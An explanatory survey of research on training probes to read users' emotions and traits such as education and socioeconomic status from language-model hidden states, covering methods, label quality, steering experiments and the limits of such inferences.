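# Reading a user's emotional state and cognitive ability from a language model's hidden states

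## Hidden states, probes and what they are asked to recover

A chatbot built on a large language model converts each message into lists of numbers, transforms them through a series of layers and uses the result to write its reply. Researchers call the intermediate lists hidden states, or activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states. It can often predict properties of a text that nobody asked the model to report, such as its sentiment, its topic or the apparent education of its writer. In conversations, a probe might also predict a user's mood or cognitive ability.

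*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which nearly a quarter of US adults use language models for mental health support. How much a researcher can conclude about a user from a probe's score depends above all on what the training labels recorded, but also on what the hidden states contain and how the probe was trained.

### From a message to hidden states

Suppose a user types, "I am so tired of this. Nobody at work listens." A tokenizer cuts the message into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. If every word and full stop gets its own token, there are twelve. *Curved Inference* (2025) describes how the model uses each token's ID number to look up a stored list of numbers, called the token's embedding. At this stage, the embedding for "tired" is the same whether the writer is tired of a job or tired from a run.

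The layers supply the context. Each one contains an attention unit, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's list on its own. The layer adds both outputs to the list it received. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, write this as an equation, which in simplified notation is:

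h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l)

Here h(t, l) is the hidden state of token t after layer l, a is the attention output and m is the feed-forward output. Researchers call the running total the residual stream because each layer adds to it rather than replacing it. This picture goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

Attention in these models covers only the current token and earlier ones. The hidden state at "tired" can therefore draw on "I am so" but not on the later complaint about work, while the state at the final full stop can draw on the whole message. The open model LLaMa2Chat-13B has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per token at each layer, so even this twelve-token message yields about 2.5 million numbers.

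All of those numbers come from the text the model received, so a hidden state cannot hold more information about a target than that text did. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) points out this limit, which mathematicians call the data-processing inequality. The layers may make a fact about the writer much easier to extract, but they cannot add one that the conversation leaves out.

A probe takes one fixed-length list of numbers as input, so the researcher has to pick a layer and then decide how to reduce the states at the many token positions to one. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) describes the two standard options. Last-token pooling keeps only h(T), the state at the final position T. Mean pooling averages the states at all positions, (h(1) + … + h(T)) / T.

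The usual reason for probing the last token is that the model predicts the next word from its hidden state, which should therefore contain the information used for that prediction. Tak and colleagues checked the last five tokens in a small Llama model and found that the emotion signal grew toward the end. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, used Reddit comments to compare the final position with an average over each comment's tokens. They grouped hidden states into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched human emotion labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The final position scored 0.171 and the average scored 0.045.

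However, Iyer and colleagues found that advantage after wrapping each comment in an instruction to identify the emotion it expressed. When they gave the model the bare comment, the best score was 0.106. The final position also comes after the comment, where the model is about to name an emotion. A person who vents to a chatbot gives no such instruction, so this result may overstate how prominent emotion is in the model's hidden states during an ordinary conversation.

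Pooling across tokens sometimes works better than using the last token alone. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) probed financial texts for environmental, social and governance content. Their best environmental probe used the last token, while their best social and governance probes used max pooling, which keeps the largest value across tokens for each number in the hidden state. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) also reports that results depended on the data. Pooling the last five or ten tokens often matched the last token on one dataset and tended to do worse on another.

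The position can also change whose emotion the probe picks up. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose turn opens with "Assistant:". Emotion readings at that colon, only a few tokens after the user's last word, followed the tone of the coming reply more closely than readings at the end of the user's message did.

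### What a probe computes

The most common probe is a logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The list w holds one weight for each number in the hidden state h. The product w·h is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any total z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as a probability. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a message's hidden state lies along it.

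To train the probe, a researcher collects messages with known labels y, say 1 for "distressed" and 0 for "calm", runs them through the language model and stores the hidden states. An optimizer then looks for the w and b that make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The part in brackets penalizes wrong predictions, especially confident ones. The last term, called L2 regularization, keeps the weights small, which matters because a probe may have thousands of weights and only hundreds of messages to learn them from. Training the probe does not change the language model.

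Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this method with LLaMa2Chat-13B in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. At each layer, they trained one probe per category against all the other categories, with L2 regularization, and they held back 20 percent of their conversations for scoring. They appended an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, "I think the {attribute} of this user is", and read the hidden state at the last token. When there are many categories, a researcher can train the probes jointly, as Tak and colleagues did for 13 emotions, with a separate set of weights for each.

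The model processes the twelve tokens of the message about work, and the researcher copies out the hidden state of the final full stop at, say, layer 20. In this simplified example, the state has three numbers instead of 5,120: 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5. The trained weights are 1.5, −0.5 and 1.0, and b is −1.0. Multiplying each number by its weight gives 1.2, 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 2.3. Adding b gives 1.3, and sigmoid(1.3) is about 0.79. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the probe classes the message as distressed.

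The figure of 0.79 estimates the probability that this message would be labeled "distressed" if it came from the same pool as the training messages. If annotators labeled the training messages by reading them, the probe predicts the label annotators would give and has no separate access to the person. The probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the direction w. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, an ordinary probe identifies only what is decodable. To show that the model uses the direction, a researcher has to intervene, for example by steering, which means adding the direction to the hidden states while the model writes and seeing whether the reply changes.

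### Cross-validation and principal components

A probe with thousands of weights can memorize its training messages, so its accuracy on them is a poor measure of how well it works on new ones. Cross-validation tests the probe on messages left out of training. Hazenoot and colleagues, for example, had 2,000 labeled sentences for each of their three topics. In five-fold cross-validation, a researcher would split each set into five parts of 400, train a probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part had been the test set once. The reported accuracy summarizes the results from all five tests.

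The best environmental probe reached 95.1 percent accuracy. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs, without a language model, reached 88.3 percent on the same sentences. On governance, the gap was much smaller, with the probe at 86.3 percent and the classifier at 85.6. A score based only on word and character counts is called the wording baseline. Without it, a reader cannot tell how much of a probe's accuracy required a language model. Cross-validation does not provide that comparison, and it can also mislead when samples are small.

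Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of hidden states varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Plotting the states along the first two directions gives a scatter plot in which happy and sad texts may form separate groups.

Sofroniew and colleagues used PCA on 171 "emotion vectors". They made each vector by averaging the hidden states from stories about one emotion and subtracting the average across all the emotions. The first component accounted for 26 percent of the variation and correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (0.81). The second accounted for 15 percent and correlated with ratings of arousal, meaning how intense or activated the emotion is (0.66). A plot of these two components would still omit 59 percent of the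 variation. PCA also finds the directions of greatest variation, whatever their source, and in a set of real messages these may reflect length or subject. To filter out variation unrelated to emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues ran PCA on emotionally neutral text and removed its main directions from their emotion vectors.

Probes trained with labels can find distinctions in hidden states that clustering without labels doesn't show. When Iyer and colleagues clustered hidden states without labels, the clearest division in all seven models was into two groups, roughly positive and negative. Linear probes on the same states recovered a good deal of a 28-category scheme, with a macro F1 between 0.36 and 0.40. (Macro F1 is the average across categories of a score that counts both missed cases and false alarms; 1 is perfect.) The lack of a visible cluster for "nervousness" in a plot is therefore weak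 evidence that the information is missing.

### Venting text

Venting text is written mainly to express distress or frustration, not to solve a problem. Chi and colleagues, drawing on earlier psychology, describe venting as open-ended disclosure aimed at emotional release and acknowledgment from others. Advice-seeking is more regulated and directed toward a solution. The same grievance might lead someone to vent by writing "Nobody at work listens" or to seek advice by writing "How should I raise this with my manager?"

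Their main study used 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from the forums r/vent and r/Venting and half from r/advice and r/needadvice. They left out posts containing words such as "venting" or "advice", so that the writer's purpose could be inferred only from the content. They drew the sample from a collection of 178,858 posts by 14,040 people, all of whom had written in both kinds of forum. Across the full collection, they compared each person's venting with their own requests for advice, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

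Venting contained more all-or-nothing language (d = 0.66) and more language associated with anger, depression, anxiety and stress (0.56 to 0.82). Requests for advice contained more tentative language (0.34) and more cooperative, helpful language (0.41). Single words separated the two even more sharply. "Fucking", "hate" and "you" were among the strongest signs of venting, and "advice", "should" and "how" were among the strongest signs of advice-seeking. Because "tired" and "so" were also signs of venting, a word counter could have flagged the example message about work without hidden states.

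Word counts can also mislead. Venting posts also scored higher on positive-emotion language (d = 0.30), but Chi and colleagues examined the topics involved and found that the words were "wish", "hope" and "miss", in posts about longing and loss. A classifier that treated such words as signs of positive emotion would infer the opposite of the writer's mood.

The forum where someone chose to post is also an imperfect label for their emotion, because a person can be in despair when asking for advice or feel fairly well while venting about a trivial annoyance.

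### Whose emotion, and which kind of ability

Another message might read, "My sister hasn't stopped crying since the funeral. I'm fine. I just wish one other person in this house would wash a dish." A probe that returns "sad" for this message might have recovered any of several things.

| Possible target | In this message | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the text | Mournful words, then irritation | Readers' ratings of the wording |
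| Emotion of someone described | The sister's grief | Labels that record who feels what |
| Emotion the model attributes to the user | Perhaps exhaustion or resentment | Tests that move an emotion from one person to another, and interventions that change the reply |
| The user's actual condition | Unknown: grief, mere annoyance, or a scene for a short story | The user's own report or a clinical measure, taken at the time of writing |

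Published probes differ in which of these their labels capture. Iyer and colleagues used Reddit comments labeled with annotators' judgments of the emotion expressed, and they state that their analysis concerns emotion in text. Sofroniew and colleagues built their vectors from stories in which a character feels a given emotion, then measured the vectors on users' messages. Tak and colleagues came closer to capturing the writer's own emotion, using 6,800 short accounts of emotional situations labeled with the emotion each writer reported. However, the labels refer to the situation in the account, not to how the writer felt while typing. Their main analysis also included only accounts on which the model's answer matched the writer's report, which leaves out people whose words gave a misleading impression.

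Sometimes a reading doesn't fit anyone in a message very well. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude messages from a user who reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, and varied only the dose. The "terrified" vector was much more active at 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous dose, than at 1,000. They interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation, since the user expresses no fear. A monitoring tool that displayed the reading as "user: terrified" would misreport the user's emotion, even though the reading reflects a real danger.

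Lasting cognitive ability also needs to be distinguished from temporary impairment, education and expertise. Lasting ability is how well a person generally reasons, remembers and understands, and psychologists measure it with standardized tests. Temporary impairment is a drop below the person's usual level, caused by lack of sleep, alcohol, illness or acute stress. Education is a record of schooling, and expertise is knowledge of a particular field. For example, a surgeon at the end of a thirty-hour shift may type a muddled question about tax. The surgeon has high ability, long education and deep medical expertise, but knows little about tax and is badly impaired that night. A probe has almost no way to separate these factors using a single message, because detecting impairment requires knowing something about how the person normally writes.

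The Reddit comparison shows how easily a probe could confuse emotional state with cognitive ability. The same people used less cognitive-processing language, the vocabulary of working something out, when they vented than when they asked for advice (d = 0.32). A classifier that treated this vocabulary as a sign of ability would rate the same person as less able when they vented. Because the study compared each writer with themselves, lasting differences in ability between people cannot explain the gap. But Chi and colleagues' design cannot distinguish whether people think less clearly when upset or simply write differently when they want sympathy rather than a plan.

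Labels for cognition tend to be less directly tied to the person than labels for emotion. Chen and colleagues trained their education probe on conversations in which language models played the users, so each label records the education level a model was told to portray rather than a person's actual schooling. Temporary impairment has received even less attention. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models also represent fatigue and disorientation, but they did not study either. In one exchange they describe, a user strung together technical terms that made no sense, and Claude's written reasoning raised the possibility of "confusion or disorganized thinking" while the "afraid" vector was active. Claude was responding to strange text, and nobody knew whether its writer was impaired.

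The phrase "cognitive state" can also be confused with cognitive ability. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026), it means how a user interprets a difficulty and plans to cope with it, and someone of any ability can have a bleak interpretation and a poor plan.

Researchers have drawn three broad conclusions from such probes. Chen and colleagues hold that a chatbot model forms an internal representation of its user, which a linear probe can read. Garg's results suggest that some of these probes mostly recover information already evident in the wording. Sofroniew and colleagues' findings suggest that a model represents the emotions in a conversation, and acts on them, without firmly assigning them to the user.

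## The case that emotion can be read from hidden states

Language models learn by predicting the next token of text that people wrote, and what people write next depends partly on how they feel. After "I am so tired of this", an angry writer may go on to blame someone, a despairing one may stop explaining, and a runner may mention a sore knee. A model will predict the continuation better if its hidden states distinguish these cases. Training should therefore favor hidden states that track emotion, even without emotion labels. Anger also has similar effects on what comes next in a tweet, a novel and a complaint to a landlord, so one shared representation of anger would use less of the model's capacity than a separate one for each kind of text.

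A linear probe should also be able to find this representation. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final hidden state by a fixed table of weights, so this step can directly use information that lies along a direction in that state. Tak and colleagues build on a broader version of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode high-level concepts as directions in their hidden states. They treat the hypothesis as an assumption that needs more research.

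Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, describe an early finding that fits the argument. Researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in an older type of network that had learned to generate reviews. Later work suggested that emotional content was spread over many neurons. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, suggest that a model learns a combined, average representation of each emotion from exposure to many kinds of emotional text. They did not test this explanation, which would require following a model through its training, so the evidence comes from models that were already trained.

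### Where in the model the signal appears

Tak and colleagues trained probes at every layer of ten models from five families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a short account of an event and asked for the emotion in it, and the probe used the last token's hidden state to choose among 13 emotions. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, accuracy rose until about layer 10 and then stayed level. Accuracy in the other models also leveled off around the middle layers. A probe with one hidden layer, which can learn curved boundaries, did considerably better than a linear probe on the early layers but stopped improving at about the same point. The early layers therefore contain some emotional information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

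They then tested whether the model used this information. Using activation patching, they ran the model on two accounts with different emotions and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. Copying early layers had no effect on the answer, but copying layers from about layer 10 onward usually switched it to the emotion of the first account. Copying only the output of the attention units worked best at layers 9 to 11. Layer 9 was also the first at which the last token drew heavily on the emotionally important words. These results suggest that a few middle layers collect the emotional content of the text and move it to the position where the model writes its answer.

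More targeted changes to the hidden states also had sensible effects. Tak and colleagues worked with directions for what psychologists call "appraisals", the judgments that give rise to emotions, such as how pleasant an event was or who was responsible for it. When they added the direction for pleasantness at layer 9, the model answered "joy" and "pride" more often. Strengthening the direction for someone else's responsibility produced more "anger", and weakening it produced more "guilt". The same changes gave implausible results in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions when asked to name an emotion.

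The results differ when the prompt doesn't ask about emotion. Other researchers had found emotion mostly in the early layers, and Maheswaran and Desarkar suspected that the disagreement came from prompts and datasets. They probed five Llama and Gemma models for six emotions, with and without an instruction to identify the emotion. On tweets with no instruction, the probe of Llama 3.1 8B reached 57 percent accuracy within the first four layers and fell to 54 percent by the last. When they put "What is the emotion expressed in the following context?" before the same tweets, accuracy started lower, at 44 percent, then rose to 81 percent and ended at 79 percent.

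Their explanation is that the later layers preserve and strengthen emotional information when it helps predict the next token, as it does when that token is the name of an emotion. When it doesn't help, other information can replace it. But the size of the effect depended on the wording of the instruction. A longer request for the same thing left the last-layer accuracy on tweets at 56 percent, almost as low as with no instruction. Tak and colleagues found that rewording their prompt made no difference, but their task always called for an emotion as the answer.

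The largest of these studies used about 400,000 short texts. Zhang and Zhong had the model Qwen3-32B sort 300,000 Reddit comments into six basic emotions and "neutral". Because many comments were neutral, they also had it rewrite some of them to express an emotion and generate about 60,000 new posts. They then trained probes at five depths in two smaller models. Random guessing among the seven labels would be right 14 percent of the time.

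| Depth in the model | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| One quarter | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| Halfway | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| Three quarters | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| Last layer | 78.8% | 76.7% |

The probe's score peaks before the last layer in both models, but it then falls by only about one percentage point, so the curve could equally be called a plateau. Before the first layer, the score is 14 percent. The probe read only the last token, whose embedding carries no information about the rest of the message. The rise from 14 percent therefore shows that the model gathers information from earlier words into the last position, but not how far the probe beats the wording baseline, which would be well above 14 percent. The probes were small two-layer networks, so their scores are not evidence that the information was linearly readable.

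The smallest model's hidden states seemed to contain more information about emotion than its answers did. When asked, Qwen3-0.6B named the right emotion 51 percent of the time, while a probe on its last layer was right 72 percent of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 79 and 81 percent. Part of the gap may exist because the probe was trained on many thousands of examples and could learn Qwen3-32B's labeling patterns from them, while the model was asked without any examples.

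Zhang and Zhong also measured how long the emotion in a user's message remains detectable during the reply. They had both models write replies of up to 512 tokens, then trained a probe to recover the original emotion from the hidden state at a given position in the reply. The probe became less accurate further into the reply, but it could still detect the emotion hundreds of tokens later. Anger and fear remained detectable longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

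The reply itself could account for some of this persistence. A hidden state 300 tokens into a reply reflects those tokens as well as the user's message, and soothing advice is a strong clue that the user was upset. The models seldom replied angrily to angry messages (with no system prompt, Qwen3-32B classified only 18 percent of Qwen3-4B's replies to them as angry), but a calm, careful reply could identify an angry user just as well. A baseline using only the replies' wording would show how much the hidden states add.

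### Directions shared across datasets and languages

A probe trained on tweets might learn features specific to angry tweets and fail on angry stories. If a model has one general representation of anger, a direction found in one kind of text should also identify anger in another.

Maheswaran and Desarkar tested this with what they call reading vectors. For each emotion, they took up to 200 texts that expressed it and paired each with a text that expressed a different emotion. They subtracted the second text's hidden state from the first's, ran PCA on the differences, and used the first principal component as the reading vector. They then checked, for new pairs, whether the text expressing the emotion lay further along the vector, which would happen half the time by chance.

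They then took vectors from scenarios that a language model had written to evoke particular emotions without using emotion keywords, and applied them to text written by people. In Llama 3.1 8B, they picked the right text with these scenario vectors 86 to 97 percent of the time on people's accounts of events, depending on the emotion. Vectors made from the accounts did no better. On tweets, the scenario vectors scored between 76 and 86 percent, and vectors made from the tweets scored between 68 and 87 percent.

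Each figure comes from the best of the model's 32 layers, which biases them all somewhat upward, and the model was again prompted for the emotion. But the comparison favored vectors from the same dataset, because Maheswaran and Desarkar tested those on new pairings of the texts they had used to make them. Vectors from other datasets still performed about as well, which is strong evidence of a shared direction. Single neurons were much less consistent. Roughly 100 to 200 neurons per layer were emotion-specific in each dataset, but only about 10 per layer were common to all the datasets.

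Even with a shared direction, the models were not good at reasoning about emotion. Maheswaran and Desarkar also gave them 200 scenarios from EmoBench, which usually involve several people with mixed or changing feelings, and asked what one person felt. With six options, Llama 3.1 8B was right 26.5 percent of the time when it answered directly and 42.5 percent when it reasoned step by step first. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 43.5 to 45.5 percent with step-by-step reasoning.

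Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, mapped the arrangement of the directions. They began with neutral sentences that had been rewritten to express different emotions, so that emotion was the main thing that varied. For each sentence, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens, subtracted the overall mean and applied singular value decomposition, which on centered data finds the same directions as PCA. They then looked at the order of the nine emotion categories along each direction in Llama 3.1 8B:

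- The first direction ran from anger and fear to happiness and excitement, which resembles valence, or how pleasant an emotion is.
- The second had fear and sadness at one end and happiness and surprise at the other. They interpret it as dominance, or a sense of control.
- The third separated excitement, happiness and envy from anger and fear, which they connect with approaching or avoiding something.
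- The fourth placed surprise and fear above happiness and neutral text, and may correspond to arousal.

The order of the categories was stable from layer to layer, with average rank correlations of 0.87, 0.83 and 0.80 for the first three directions. (A rank correlation of 1 means an identical order.) The first direction also agrees with the main axis that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude and with the positive and negative clusters that Iyer and colleagues found in seven models. The names of the later directions are less certain, because several psychological terms could fit the same ordering of only nine categories, and fear is opposite happiness on each of the first three directions.

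Reichman and colleagues tested whether this arrangement carried over to eight collections of text by human writers, including English Reddit comments and news headlines, Spanish tweets, Hindi stories, Italian comments from YouTube and Facebook, French texts for children, and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. For each emotion, they compared the average hidden state in a collection with the average for the rewritten sentences, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 across models and was about as high for other languages as for English. The result would mean more if mismatched pairs, such as anger in one collection and happiness in another, were much less similar, but these averages don't show whether they are.

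The distances between texts carried over less well. Reichman and colleagues divided the distance between two texts in one collection's space by the corresponding distance in the space of the rewritten sentences. The average ratio would ideally be 1, and it was 0.97 for English in the original Llama 3.1 8B, before training to follow instructions. But distances were badly distorted in about half the layers of another model, the instruction-trained OLMo 2, and in 43 percent of Llama's layers for Reddit comments. A probe's direction can therefore be right for a new kind of text while its cutoff between "angry" and "not angry" is wrong, so the probe may need retraining or at least recalibration before anyone uses it on private conversations.

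They also trained a small network to shift hidden states within this space. On English text, the shift raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B answered with the target emotion from 9 percent to 83 percent. This shows that changes in the space can control the model's answer. Because the network was trained specifically to make the model produce the target word, the result is weaker evidence that the model relies on the same axes when nobody intervenes.

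### Why the same model scores 99.9 percent or 30 percent

Some probes of emotion make almost no errors. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 arithmetic and science problems in six emotional styles. They averaged the last-layer hidden states of each version and trained a probe on these averages to distinguish the emotional rewrites from the originals and two kinds of unemotional rewrite. The probe was right 99.9 percent of the time. Yet when Reichman and colleagues trained probes to name the emotion in human-written text, the probes on the original Llama 3.1 8B scored from 29 percent on the German plays to 55 percent on English tweets.

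The table puts these results beside others from Llama 3.1 8B. For Maheswaran and Desarkar, it gives last-layer scores without an instruction.

| Texts | Where the labels came from | Categories | Always guessing the most common label | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional rewrites against other versions (Dokme and colleagues) | Known from how each text was made | 2 | 57% | 99.9% |
| Scenarios by a language model (Maheswaran and Desarkar) | The emotion each scenario was meant to evoke | 6 | 18% | 95% |
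| Reddit comments, rewrites and generated posts (Zhang and Zhong) | Qwen3-32B | 7 | 14% | 77% |
| People's accounts of events (Maheswaran and Desarkar) | The writers' own reports | 6 | 17% | 72% |
| Tweets (Maheswaran and Desarkar) | Hashtags | 6 | 35% | 54% |
| Eight human-written collections (Reichman and colleagues) | Differs by collection | Differs by collection | Differs by collection | 29–55% |

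The number of categories explains part of the range. A probe has to rule out one alternative when there are two categories but five when there are six, and some of those may be similar, such as anger and disgust. Suppose a probe ranks the right emotion above any given alternative 90 percent of the time, and these comparisons are independent. With six emotions it would be right 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the time, and with 13 it would be right only 28 percent of the time. Real comparisons aren't independent, so these figures are rough, but they show how a good signal can produce a modest score.

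But Maheswaran and Desarkar's three results all use six categories and the same kind of probe, and they still range from 54 to 95 percent. A shortage of training data can't be the reason, because the two researchers trained on 6,000 tweets and only 1,000 scenarios. The remaining differences are in the labels and the texts.

Wrong labels lower a probe's score even when the probe is right. If a probe identifies the true emotion with probability a, a fraction q of the labels are wrong, and the errors fall evenly over the other k − 1 categories, its measured accuracy is:

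a(1 − q) + (1 − a) · q / (k − 1)

If 30 percent of the labels in a six-category dataset were wrong, a probe that identified the correct emotion 80 percent of the time would score only 57 percent. Hashtag labels on tweets are probably often wrong, since people also use hashtags for jokes, sarcasm and topics. Labels from a language model have errors too. In Zhang and Zhong's dataset, for example, "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" is labeled "sadness".

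A writer's own report avoids that problem but may record something the text doesn't reveal. Tak and colleagues note that people who read the accounts they used chose the writer's label from 13 emotions only about 50 percent of the time, where chance is about 7 percent. For example, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is labeled "pride", but a reader could reasonably have chosen "joy". A probe can do better than these readers by learning how writers tend to use the labels.

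The 99.9 percent result depends most on how the texts were made. Dokme and colleagues trained language models to rewrite the problems, usually with an existing emotion classifier guiding the training. From the versions that preserved a problem's meaning, they chose the one that differed most from the original. In one rewrite, a man has to "drive west for a disgusting 5 hours". The rewrites were easier for a classifier to sort than for people. The classifier recognized the intended emotion in 99.3 percent of a sample, while human readers recognized it in 86.9 percent.

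The same hidden states also contain information about differences unrelated to emotion. Dokme and colleagues trained a four-way probe to separate originals, emotional rewrites, neutralized rewrites and plain paraphrases, and its average F1 for paraphrases was 0.89. The paraphrases contained filler such as "promptly" and "exactly" but no emotional content. A probe can evidently detect patterns left by a particular rewriting process, which may explain some of the near-perfect score for emotional rewrites. Slightly more than half of the non-neutral examples in Zhang and Zhong's dataset were also rewritten or generated, including 77 percent of the fear examples.

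The lowest scores partly reflect the method. Reichman and colleagues gave their probes only the part of each hidden state that lay in the space derived from their rewritten sentences, which discards anything specific to real tweets or plays. Their restricted probe scored 35 percent on a collection of hashtag-labeled tweets with the original Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent with the instruction-trained version. Maheswaran and Desarkar's unrestricted probe scored 79 percent on the same collection with the instruction-trained version when the prompt asked for the emotion. One set of scores also seems to reflect a fault in the evaluation. Every model except the original Llama scored exactly 11 percent on a different collection of English and Spanish tweets, which is what guessing among nine categories would give.

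The results on people's written accounts and tweets are the best guide for a tool that reads users' messages, because people wrote those texts and the model was not told to look for emotion. These results suggest that a probe of an 8-billion-parameter model can pick the correct emotion out of six between half and three quarters of the time. Removing explicit emotion words from the accounts lowered the score from 72 to 65 percent.

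### What emotional wording does to reasoning

Dokme and colleagues used the rewritten problems mainly to test whether emotional wording makes models worse at reasoning. They gave 18 models the original problems and 5,400 emotional versions with the same numbers and relationships. Accuracy usually fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. When the 12 open models answered without step-by-step reasoning, their average accuracy fell from 78.6 to 73.5 percent on grade-school math and from 82.5 to 76.3 percent on science questions. The strongest models lost less accuracy. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, went from 97.0 to 95.8 percent on the math problems and from 96.5 to 96.2 percent on the science questions, and both differences are close to noise.

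The emotional rewrites probably did not lower accuracy by damaging the content of the problems. When a second rewrite removed the emotional language, without access to the original problems, the models again solved 70 percent of the problems they had missed because of the emotional version. Plain paraphrases of similar length changed accuracy by about 1 point in no consistent direction, and archaic and bureaucratic styles did not lower it. Telling the models to ignore emotional language helped two of the eight and made the drop in accuracy larger for five.

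Disgust lowered accuracy the most, by an average of 6.4 points, followed by fear at 5.2. Joy lowered it by only 1.9. However, revolting descriptions that contained no emotion words also lowered accuracy, by about 3.5 points. Dokme and colleagues conclude that emotionally charged content competes with the problem for the model's attention. Their analysis of errors by four small models supports this. On emotional versions, 30 percent of the errors involved overlooking a key part of the problem because of the surrounding language, compared with 14 percent on paraphrases and 4.5 percent on originals. For example, given the disgusted version of the problem about the man who drives west and then east, a small Qwen model added the two distances instead of subtracting them.

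Dokme and colleagues also measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the hidden states of each rewrite and those of its original. The average distance was 0.19 to 0.26 for emotional versions, depending on the emotion, 0.07 for neutralized versions, and 0.04 for paraphrases. Disgust and fear caused both the largest shifts and the largest losses in accuracy. This pattern did not hold for the other emotions. Joy shifted the hidden states more than sadness did, but sadness reduced accuracy about twice as much, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to how much a given emotion will disrupt the model's reasoning.

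## The case that models hold a picture of their user, including how able the user is

The emotion in a text can belong to anyone the text mentions. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a chatbot model also represents the person it is talking to, including lasting traits such as age and education. The argument from next-word prediction applies here too, since a retired teacher and a twelve-year-old who both ask about volcanoes will ask different follow-up questions. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also points to a later stage of training, in which developers train chatbots to write replies that human raters score highly. A reply that suits the rater tends to score better.

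*From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024) describes a chat with ChatGPT in Portuguese, where adjectives agree with a person's gender. ChatGPT used a masculine form for the user, then switched to a feminine one after the user mentioned wearing a dress. The model might have updated an internal record of the user's gender, or it might have relied on a direct association between "dress" and feminine word endings, without representing the user.

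### Probes trained on role-played users

In 2024, Chen, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues looked for such a record in LLaMa2Chat-13B. Few real conversations come with reliable facts about the user, so the researchers had language models play users with assigned traits. The traits were age (child, adolescent, adult or older adult), gender (female or male), education (some schooling, high school, or college and above) and socioeconomic status (lower, middle or upper).

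They trained two kinds of probe for each trait. The "reading" probes took the hidden state after the added words "I think the {attribute} of this user is" and were 94 to 98 percent accurate. The "control" probes took the hidden state at the end of the user's own message, with nothing added, and were 91 to 96 percent accurate. The added words prompt the model to work out the trait, so the reading probes could be detecting an inference that the model doesn't make in ordinary use. But the control probes were only a few points less accurate, so most of the information is already present when the model starts its reply. However, the accuracies alone don't show that the model infers anything about the user, because Garg found that the wording of the conversations predicts every trait almost as well.

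The researchers then steered the model. They multiplied a control probe's weights w by a constant N and added the result to the hidden states in some of the layers while the model wrote its reply:

h′ = h + N · w

In one example, a user who lives in Boston asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. When the hidden states were steered toward middle socioeconomic status, the chatbot listed airlines with "direct or connecting flights". When they were steered toward low status, it wrote that there were no direct flights and suggested connections through cities such as Los Angeles. These replies contradict each other, so at least one gave the user false information.

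Viégas and Wattenberg also tested whether the status probe responded to the user or only to expensive words. They filled in the sentences "I have a {brand} car" and "George told me his friend has a {brand} car" with brands from Kia to Rolls-Royce, and recorded the probe's estimate of the user's status each time. A classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word would respond about equally to a change of brand in either sentence, because it can't take account of who owns the car. They conclude from the comparison that the probe reflects the user's own circumstances. This is better evidence for a user model than high accuracy on role-played chats, although it covers only one trait and one type of possession.

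### The same test in other models

In *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues extended this work to several open models. They used causal mediation analysis to test whether a user's traits affect the model's replies through its representation of the user. They measured how traits in the conversation changed the probe's reading, then edited the hidden states and measured how the replies to 120 requests changed.

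Chen and colleagues report that editing the hidden states had the same effects on replies as stating the user's trait in the prompt. They also report that the representation of the user influenced replies in every model they tested. When they gradually increased the user's represented socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the model suggested rose in steps. Damage to the hidden states could also change replies, but it would be unlikely to raise prices in steps.

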